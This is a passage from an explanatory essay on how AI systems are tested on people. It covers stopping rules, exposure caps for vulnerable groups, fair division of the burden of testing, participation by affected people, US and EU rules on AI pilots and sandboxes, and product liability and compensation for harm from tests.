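Under the same principle, Robodebt's officials would have kept getting payroll records from employers. That would have prevented many false debts but slowed the reviews that the government wanted to speed up.

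Consent does little to protect bystanders, but safety equipment and crash reports protect pedestrians without requiring them to do anything. Millar and Heppner do not call for randomised trials or onerous testing before release, and they leave open whether industry or the law should enforce their principles.

### Making decisions reversible

If the city collects no money until a staff member has confirmed each decision and any appeal is over, most of the 30 harmed people might face a delay and some paperwork instead of losing €500. The city would need more staff time and would collect some money late or never. Delaying action this way doesn't work where the first error does the damage, as with an arrest, a car crash or a missed cancer.

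Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that the evidence required for a change to a medical AI system should depend on how much harm the change could do, how many patients it reaches, how closely clinicians oversee it and how quickly the hospital can undo it. A blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored rollout may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change, but a broad, risky change that is hard to reverse needs a test in the setting where staff will use it.

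Agencies usually reverse a decision only when someone challenges it. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, point out that challenges can also reveal systemic errors. If one person proves that a debt came from a faulty calculation, the agency can look for the same fault in everyone else's file. An agency that relies on appeals alone may find such a fault late, as happened with Robodebt, so agencies should also check a random sample of unchallenged decisions.

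### Stopping rules

Suppose the city expects its system to harm no more than 1% of people, and decides in advance to halt the test if it finds that at least 11 of the first 500 were harmed. This rule has about a 1% chance of halting the test needlessly if the true rate is 1%, and about a 99% chance of halting it if the true rate is 4%. At the 4% rate, the system will have harmed about 20 people after the first 500, compared with 120 if the test had continued to 3,000.

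This protection slows the test, because the city has to pause after the first 500 people until any harm to them has had time to appear. The rule also depends on the city finding the harm. If the true rate of harm is 4% but the city notices only half of the cases, the chance of halting falls from 99% to about 42%.

A single threshold can also miss harm to one group. If the system harms 4% of poor residents and 1% of other residents, a random sample of 500 people will contain about eight harmed people, four of them poor. The test would continue about four times out of five. A separate threshold for poor residents would help, although each extra threshold makes a needless halt more likely.

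Operators increasingly use one AI model, called an AI judge, to grade the output of another, which could make a stopping rule useless. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a system that supports decisions about children's care. When asked for a simple pass or fail, AI judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe, so a test that relied on those verdicts would have continued. Abou Mrad and colleagues want clinicians to review a random sample of the cases that a judge has not flagged. They also want hospitals to set criteria in advance for withdrawing a system if clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores are improving.

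### Caps on exposure, and the problem of small groups

A cap limits how many members of a group an operator may test. With a cap of 600 poor residents, for example, the city would have to find the other 2,400 people elsewhere, which could take longer and cost more.

This cap keeps each group's share of the test in proportion to its size, but it doesn't account for how much harm an error does to each person. Suppose the same error does three times as much harm to a poor resident as to anyone else. To equalise the expected harm per resident, the city would have to make poor residents a third as likely as others to be tested. It would then test about 231 poor residents and 2,769 others. With so few poor residents in the test, the city might not learn whether the system is safe for them.

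The conflict is greater for a small group. By the rule of three, the city needs to test 3,000 members of a group to rule out a harm rate above 1 in 1,000. If the group makes up 5% of the sample, the city has to test 60,000 people to include that many. The table assumes that the system harms 1 in 1,000 people in every group.

| Design | Members of the group tested | Others tested | Members harmed, on average | Others harmed, on average |
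|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of 3,000 | 150 | 2,850 | 0.15 | 2.85 |
| Random draw of 60,000 | 3,000 | 57,000 | 3 | 57 |
| Extra members of the group | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 3 |

The first design exposes few people but reveals little about the group. The second gives enough evidence and shares the risk equally, but it exposes most of the city. The third gives the same evidence about the group and harms 54 fewer people, but half of those it harms come from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Its members are no worse off under the third design than under the second, since 3,000 of them take part in both. It may still look as if the city has singled them out, and they should have a say in whether the evidence is worth the risk.

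A shadow test avoids part of this dilemma. A city that handles 5,000 cases a month could run the system on 60,000 cases in a year without acting on its output. These would include 3,000 from the group, so the city would learn how accurate the system is for them. Twenty cities could also test 3,000 people each and combine their data, provided they all used the same version. This would still expose 60,000 people in total, but no city would have to test most of its residents. However, the combined result could be good even if the system worked badly in one city.

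### Dividing the cost of learning

Computer scientists study the same conflict with a model called a multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses between options without knowing how good each one is on average. Trying an option reveals something about it, but the person who gets a bad option loses out. Regret is the total loss compared with always choosing the best option. In a test of medical treatments, regret is the benefit patients miss because doctors are still finding out what works.

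Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compare someone who learns only from their own choices with a free rider who watches that learner. The regret of a learner using standard methods, meaning the expected loss from not always making the best choice, grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of choices. The free rider's regret never passes a fixed limit. In an invented example, if the learner's expected loss after *t* choices is €100 × ln(*t*), it is about €690 after 1,000 choices and €1,380 after a million, while the free rider's might level off at €200.

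This result assumes that each option is equally good for everyone and that the learner has tried each one often enough. Under a slightly different assumption about the learner, the free rider can copy the learner's most frequent choice without seeing the results.

Free riding is harder when people differ. In a second version of the model, how well an option suits someone depends on that person's characteristics. The free rider then needs to know other people's characteristics as well as their results, and must resemble some combination of those people. If either kind of information is missing, the free rider's regret may grow logarithmically too. In AI tests, a rich district can therefore learn a great deal at little risk by waiting for a poor district to finish testing, but only if the system works similarly in both places.

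Jung and colleagues measure this advantage but do not propose a fair way to divide it. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) proposes one. In its model, one decision-maker serves several groups and uses what it learns from each to help the others. The decision-maker knows which options each group can have, but not how good they are. A group's gain from sharing is the regret it would have on its own minus its regret in the shared system.

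In their simplest example, groups A and B can both try a new option. Suppose it turns out to have an average value of 0, while A's existing option is worth 0.5 and B's is worth 0.7. Each trial of the new option therefore costs A 0.5 and B 0.7. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1, a group learning alone needs about

trials = 2 ÷ (cost per trial)² × ln(*n*)

where *n* is the number of people who have passed through the system. Group A needs more trials because a small difference is harder to detect. Multiplying the trials by the cost of each gives the loss, which the table shows in multiples of ln(*n*).

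| How the groups learn | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Together, with the lowest total loss | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Together, with a bargained division | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

The decision-maker keeps the total loss as low as possible by trying the new option only on A, which loses less from each trial. B learns from the trials without taking part in them, and A is no better off than if it had learned alone. Baek and Farias prove that, in the model, any method that minimises total regret leaves a group with no gain from sharing whenever that group's best available option is worse than every other group's.

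The reasoning behind Akido's tests on homeless people is similar. People with the worst alternatives seem to have the least to lose from each trial, so testing on them looks efficient. The theorem shows that they can end up being tested on while better-off groups benefit.

For the bargained division, Baek and Farias use a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the groups' gains. The product is zero if any group gains nothing, so the rule picks a division in which every group gains whenever one exists. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It leaves no way to give one group more without giving another less, treats identical groups alike, does not depend on the units used to measure each group's gains, and gives the same result if an option it would not have selected is removed.

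The method works like a quota that adjusts as evidence comes in. When a person arrives, the decision-maker checks whether that person's group has done less than its share of testing on an option that still looks promising. If so, the person gets that option. Otherwise, the person gets whichever option has done best so far.

In the example, fairness raises the total loss by about 10% in the long run, but in a simulation with 3,000 people the increase was only 4.7%. Baek and Farias also applied their model to records of 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely between people. They compared the gains of three racial groups, which they call A, B and C.

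| Gain from sharing | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total regret | 23.7 | 69.2 | 7.6 | 100.4 |
| Bargained division | 25.6 | 49.4 | 24.6 | 99.6 |

Group C's gain more than tripled, while the total fell by less than 1%. No patient received a dose because of this exercise, so it shows only what the method could do. The total gain can also fall much more. In simulated cases designed to be lopsided, fairness typically reduced it by 33% with three groups and 52% with fifty.

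The model leaves out some of what makes real tests unfair. It takes each group's existing options as given, even if one group has worse ones because of past injustice. Because the rule does not depend on the units used for each group, it gives a poor group no extra protection when the same loss hurts its members three times as much. It is also designed for an operator that can choose between several options for each new person, as in some drug trials. A city with a single fraud-detection model could use the idea of a quota, but not the whole method.

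### A voice or a veto for the people affected

Someone has to choose the caps, the stopping rule and the definition of harm. Anna Lenhart proposes in *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that the US government involve people affected by AI decisions in such choices.

Lenhart takes as a model the Patient Representative Program of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. AIDS patients had campaigned for a say in how drugs were tested, and the FDA now recruits and trains patients to advise on matters such as trial design, which results to measure, and how to weigh risks against benefits.

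Under the proposal, the agency that handles much of the federal government's purchasing would consult representatives when it buys AI systems for important decisions about individuals. They would help it identify risks, plan tests and monitor performance. The national standards agency would involve them in drafting standards for particular uses, such as hiring. Congress could add similar programmes to new AI laws. An agency could recruit representatives for hiring software, for example, through job centres and libraries. It would train them in its procedures and in how to work on equal terms with academics and industry experts.

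This could reveal problems that an accuracy score would not show. A welfare claimant might point out that a letter gives too little time to find old payslips, or that a wrong decision just before rent is due does more harm than one a week later. It takes time, money and training, and a few people cannot speak for everyone. Lenhart responds that representatives often have links to a wider community and can pass on its experiences.

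The greater danger is what Lenhart calls "participation washing", in which an agency consults people for show and then ignores them. The proposal calls for evaluating how much influence representatives have, but it gives them no more power to stop a test than Amsterdam's Participation Council had.

A veto would give the people affected real power, but it could also block tests that would help them. If the council had been able to veto Smart Check from the start, Amsterdam might never have measured its caseworkers' bias. A council's members might also disagree with many of the people they represent.

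As a compromise, the operator could still test its system, but representatives could delay the test until elected politicians had voted on it and given their reasons in public. Representatives could also help set the stopping rule, so the operator would no longer decide alone how much harm was too much. They could receive reports of harm directly and pause the test once the harm crossed the threshold.

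## The law on pilots, and who pays when a test does harm

Quotas, stopping rules and outside representatives cost money or delay a launch, so many operators will adopt them only if the law requires it. Medical research has had binding rules for decades, but many AI tests fall outside them. Governments have begun to write rules for AI pilots, but those rules differ widely in how much they protect people. If a test harms someone, liability law determines whether that person receives any compensation.

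### Why research rules miss many AI tests

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, put the principles of the Belmont Report into law. When the rule applies in full, an ethics committee called an institutional review board must approve the research, and researchers usually need the subjects' informed consent. The definitions in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) leave out many AI tests. The rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise brings under it, so it usually does not apply to a company that tests a chatbot on its own customers at its own expense.

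The research must also be designed to produce "generalizable knowledge". An agency that only wants to know whether its own software works can call the test quality assurance. An article published by The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, criticises the latest revision of the rule for not settling when quality assurance activities need review. The label can determine whether patients are asked for specific consent, as it did in Penda Health's two Nairobi studies.

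Even academic AI research can escape review, because the Common Rule protects only the people a study is about. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that review boards such as Stanford University's treat a study of an algorithm as a study of software, not people. The boards are also told not to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

The rule exempts federal projects that study or improve public benefit programmes, including changes to how people obtain benefits or how the government pays for services. A pilot like Medicare's WISeR appears to qualify. The exemption has a reasonable defence. Governments routinely change benefit rules without asking each recipient, and requiring consent only for pilots would give agencies a reason to skip them. But the exemption also removes independent review from the tests that people find hardest to refuse.

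*Rethinking the Regulatory Triggers for Prospective Ethics Review* (2021) proposes dropping generalisable knowledge as the test for ethics review and instead basing review on whether some people bear more than minimal risk for the benefit of others. A risky welfare pilot would then need review, whatever the agency called it.

As another remedy, one of Stanford's AI funding programmes releases grants to the university's researchers only after a panel has discussed a project's risks to society with the applicants. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year. In a survey, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers do not show that the projects became safer. The method could also work for governments, since a finance ministry could withhold a pilot's budget until someone independent had reviewed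 the plan.

### The US exemption for government pilots

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its director, Russell Vought, issued the current rules on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. They largely continue the previous administration's approach, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

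The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train staff, keep humans in charge, offer appeals where appropriate and take feedback from the public.

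Pilots are exempt from these safeguards on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- People who may interact with the AI can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the safeguards "where practicable".

The case for an exemption is that a full impact assessment may take longer than a two-week trial with 50 people. If small tests are too much trouble, agencies may run fewer of them and find faults only once a system is in full use.

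The conditions are loose, however. The memo sets no maximum number of people or months, so an agency could argue that a pilot lasting several years is limited. The chief AI officer who certifies the pilot is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency. An agency that waives a safeguard for a system in full use must publish a summary of its reasons, but the conditions for pilots don't require this.

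The opt-out also covers only people who "may interact with the AI". That includes a patient typing questions into a chatbot, but arguably not a welfare applicant scored by a hidden model. The people who know least about a test could therefore have the weakest claim to leave it. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so people could not enforce it in court.

### What the EU requires of a real-world test

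The European Union's AI Act is stricter. It generally exempts research and development before a product's release, but *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns researchers that the exemption does not cover real-world tests of high-risk systems. High-risk uses include several kinds of police work and deciding who gets public benefits.

Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for such tests outside a regulatory sandbox. The table compares these conditions with the American exemption, using the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

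| | US memo M-25-21 | EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The agency's own chief AI officer | A national regulator; in most cases 30 days' silence counts as approval |
| Consent | Opt-in and opt-out "when possible" | Informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Duration | "Limited" | Six months, and up to six more if the provider notifies the regulator and explains why |
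| Vulnerable groups | No specific condition | "Appropriately protected" if vulnerable because of age or disability |
| Reversibility | No specific condition | Staff must be able to reverse and disregard the AI's output |
| Serious harm | Monitoring where practicable | The provider must report it, then fix the problem or suspend or end the test |

Under Article 61, the provider, meaning the company or agency that develops the system, must tell people the test's purpose, length and possible inconvenience, and how to have the AI's decision reversed. People can refuse to take part, or leave at any time, without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. If these rules had applied to Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, the city would have needed each applicant's consent and another way to process applications from people who refused.

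Article 60 of the Act requires extra protection for test participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but not because of poverty. A test on homeless adults would therefore need no extra protection on account of their homelessness. Article 5 is broader, banning AI that harmfully exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".

Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test and its outcome must have no negative effect on the subjects, and the police must delete their data afterwards. This comes close to requiring a shadow test. Chicago's list of people at risk would not have qualified, since it led to more police contact. Deleting the data protects privacy, but it could also leave someone who suspects the test harmed them unable to prove it.

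Bystanders have weaker protection, because the consent rules protect "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. A pedestrian hit by a test car is not clearly a participant.

Neither approach guarantees that information about tests will be public. EU providers must register their tests in a database, but by default only regulators can see the entries. Robodebt would probably have fallen outside both sets of rules, because their definitions of AI exclude simple rule-based systems.

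### How the 2026 amendments changed the rules and dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left Article 60's conditions on consent, duration, vulnerable groups, reversibility and police tests unchanged. Article 60 originally let companies test only systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as welfare and policing. Companies can now also test AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, under the same conditions. Other laws on testing those products still apply.

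A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products. It keeps the conditions on consent, duration and liability but drops the requirement that staff be able to reverse the AI's output. The omission is understandable, because a collision can't be reversed, but it leaves out the safeguard where errors are most likely to be permanent. The Act leaves each state to decide what "a high level of protection" requires instead.

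The amendments also postponed several deadlines.

| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for real-world tests under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for sensitive uses, such as welfare and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox available in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

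Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* confirms that Article 60 took effect on the original date. A test that meets all the conditions does not count as putting the system into service, so the provider avoids the full requirements for high-risk AI. But those requirements have been delayed and do not apply to welfare or police systems until December 2027. Until then, an agency that starts using such a system as a finished product may face fewer duties under the Act than one that says it is running a test.

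Such an agency could benefit for even longer, because the European Union's official text exempts systems already in use when the requirements take effect, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must still make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Data protection and equality law apply in the meantime.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which a company can try a system under relaxed or specially adapted rules. In the EU's version, the company and a regulator agree on a plan, and the regulator can suspend the test if there is no effective way to reduce a serious risk. A company that follows the plan in good faith avoids fines under the AI Act but remains liable for harm to other people. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) finds little detail in the Act on how sandbox testing should work. Article 61's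 consent rules apply to tests outside sandboxes, so the protection of people in sandbox tests may depend on what the regulator negotiates.

Since 2024, Utah's AI office has been able to agree to relax particular state rules for a company that shows it has the expertise and money to run a limited test, and a plan to monitor the risks. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, covering about 190 common medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval.

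Patients choose to use the service and can still see a doctor, which makes this test easier to justify than a compulsory one. The early reviews should catch common errors, but by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious-error rate of 1.2%.

Supporters of sandboxes argue that some rules were written for work done by humans, and so block useful products without making anyone safer. A sandbox also lets regulators see results that a company might otherwise keep to itself. Critics reply that the suspended rule may be the one protecting the public, and that an office set up to attract AI companies may be slow to stop their tests.

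These objections are stronger against the SANDBOX Act, a bill that US Senator Ted Cruz proposed in September 2025. It would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. A decade-long exemption is hard to describe as a test. Utah's agreements under the 2024 law last up to a year and can be extended once for the same length.

### Fault, strict liability and no-fault compensation

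Under fault liability, injured people have to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss. Under strict product liability, they have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Under no-fault compensation, they have to prove only that the test caused the injury. The table shows who would typically bear the loss when an AI tool injures a patient during a test.

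| What went wrong | Fault | Strict liability with a development-risk defence | Strict liability without the defence | No-fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company skipped a standard check | Company | Company | Company | Company or fund |
| The company took reasonable care but missed a discoverable defect | Patient | Company | Company | Company or fund |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | Patient | Patient | Company | Company or fund |
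| The tool was not defective, but a known and accepted risk occurred | Patient | Patient | Patient | Company or fund |

A test exists to find faults that nobody knows about, so the third row matters especially to the first people exposed. The cost of proof can also deter people from suing. Suppose a patient has lost €3,000, has a 40% chance of winning in court, and would have to pay €2,000 in legal costs, win or lose. Suing would bring in only €1,200 on average, so the patient would do better to drop the claim. A no-fault scheme with a simple form could pay in such cases.

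Medicine already has schemes of this kind. EU law requires member states to have a system, such as insurance, for compensating people injured in clinical trials, though not all of these systems are no-fault. For research with more than minimal risk, the US Common Rule only requires researchers to tell participants whether compensation is available, not to provide any.

India's 2019 rules on clinical trials include a formula for deaths that a trial causes:

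compensation = *B* × *F* × *R* ÷ 99.37

*B* is 800,000 rupees. *F* depends on age and falls from 228.54 for people aged 16 or under to 99.37 for those aged 65 or over. *R* depends on the person's health before the trial and ranges from 0.5 for someone terminally ill to 4 for a healthy volunteer. The family of a healthy 65-year-old would receive 3.2 million rupees, and the family of a healthy 16-year-old about 7.4 million.

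The formula does not include income, so a labourer's family receives as much as a banker's. Ordinary damages for lost earnings are higher for people who earned more, which makes it cheaper to injure poor people. A flat scale removes that incentive, although it may undercompensate a high earner's family.

No-fault schemes still lead to disputes about whether the test caused the injury. They can also make operators less careful if the public funds the compensation. Charging each operator for the harm its own tests cause would reduce that problem.

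### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive covers software, including AI, whether it runs on a device or online, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

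Injured people must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. Courts also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury. Because the AI Act has been delayed, some claimants will be unable to rely on this last presumption.

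The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for things people use only for work. It protects anyone injured by a defective product, so a driver or a pedestrian hurt by a defective beta version of driver-assistance software could claim.

It is less clear whether people injured in a formal test before a product's release could claim under the directive. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The AI Act treats an approved real-world test as neither, but only for the Act's own purposes, and the directive has its own definitions. Article 60 of the Act makes providers liable for harm "under applicable Union and national liability law", which leaves open whether the directive applies. If courts decide that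 it does not, someone injured in an approved test could have to prove fault, while a customer injured after release would not.

### Who pays for a defect that nobody could discover

The directive keeps the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance or on competitors having missed the fault too.

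The relevant period includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, for example through software updates. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that is undiscoverable in January, when it harms 20 people. Their reports reveal the fault in February, but the company leaves it in place and it harms 30 more people in March. The company could use the defence against the January claims, which would leave the first 20 people to bear their own losses, but not against the March claims.

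Courts have disagreed about what must be undiscoverable for the defence to apply. In 1999 a Dutch court accepted the defence in a case about HIV-infected blood because no test could have detected the infection in that donation. In 2001 an English court rejected it in a case brought by 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood. The court held that the defence was unavailable because the risk of infection was already known, even if nobody could identify the infected bags.

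The same disagreement could arise over AI. Language models are known to give false answers sometimes, so a company could hardly argue under the English reasoning that a dangerous false answer was an unknown risk. That argument might succeed under the Dutch reasoning if no available test could have revealed that particular failure.

EU countries can make manufacturers pay even for undiscoverable defects. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence that a defect was undiscoverable for all products. Spain excluded it for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. Germany made drug companies liable under a separate law on medicines. States can keep such exclusions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. They can add new ones only for specific types of product, where the public interest justifies it and the measure is proportionate.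 A country could try to exclude the defence for medical AI, for example, but would find it harder to do so for all AI.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own, which are the most common harms in welfare tests. Suppose a faulty AI system stops someone's benefit of €900 a month for three months, and the person pays €300 in late fees and loan interest. A successful appeal would normally recover the €2,700, but the directive gives the person no right to compensation for the €300 or for three months without enough money.

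If the episode caused a recognised psychiatric illness, the directive could cover the treatment and lost earnings. But the claim would usually be against the company that made the software, not the agency that relied on it. If the agency had built the system itself, the directive might not apply, because it concerns products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 that could have helped with some of these claims. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

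Claimants therefore depend on national law and other EU rules. Data protection law allows compensation if an operator's unlawful use of personal data causes financial loss or distress, but the person has to prove both the breach and the damage. An operator that runs a lawful pilot and makes an honest mistake may owe nothing beyond the corrected benefit. Robodebt's victims received more than a refund of the debts they had repaid, but only after two class actions.

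### Whether strict liability delays useful products

Companies argue that making them pay for undiscoverable defects cannot make products safer, because nobody can take precautions against an unknown danger. They say it would only raise prices and delay products that could help people. Insurers would struggle to set a premium for a risk nobody can estimate, and small companies could least afford a mistake.

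There is evidence that liability can suppress innovation. Around 1990, lawsuits over failed jaw implants in the United States extended to raw-material suppliers, and some large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patenting of medical implants then fell sharply compared with patenting of other medical devices. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that higher liability costs in American manufacturing were associated with more product research up to a point, but with less when the costs became very high.

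The usual reply is that someone has to bear the loss, and the company can spread it across its customers. Suppose a million people buy a product with an undiscoverable defect that injures 20 of them, each of whom loses €100,000. Compensating them all would add €2 to the price. If the company can use the defence, those 20 people bear the whole €2 million. The argument is strong when injuries are rare, but the company may not know beforehand whether it will have to pay 20 people or 20,000.

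Liability can also affect which defects become discoverable. A company that must pay for unknown defects has more reason to fund longer shadow tests and better ways of finding faults than one that can rely on the defence. Finland and Luxembourg managed without the defence for decades, but both are small markets, so their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if the whole EU abolished it.

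After lawsuits in the 1980s drove several makers of childhood vaccines out of the US market, Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme as a compromise. A tax on vaccines funds the scheme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People with a listed injury that appears within a set time generally do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. The scheme pays at most $250,000 for a death. Most people must apply to it before they can sue the manufacturer.

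A similar levy on AI pilots could pay injured people quickly and limit companies' costs. It would be harder to run than one for vaccines, which have a fairly short list of known injuries. An AI system can wrongly stop a benefit, miss a cancer or send police to the wrong home, so each kind of test would need its own list of harms and scale of payments.
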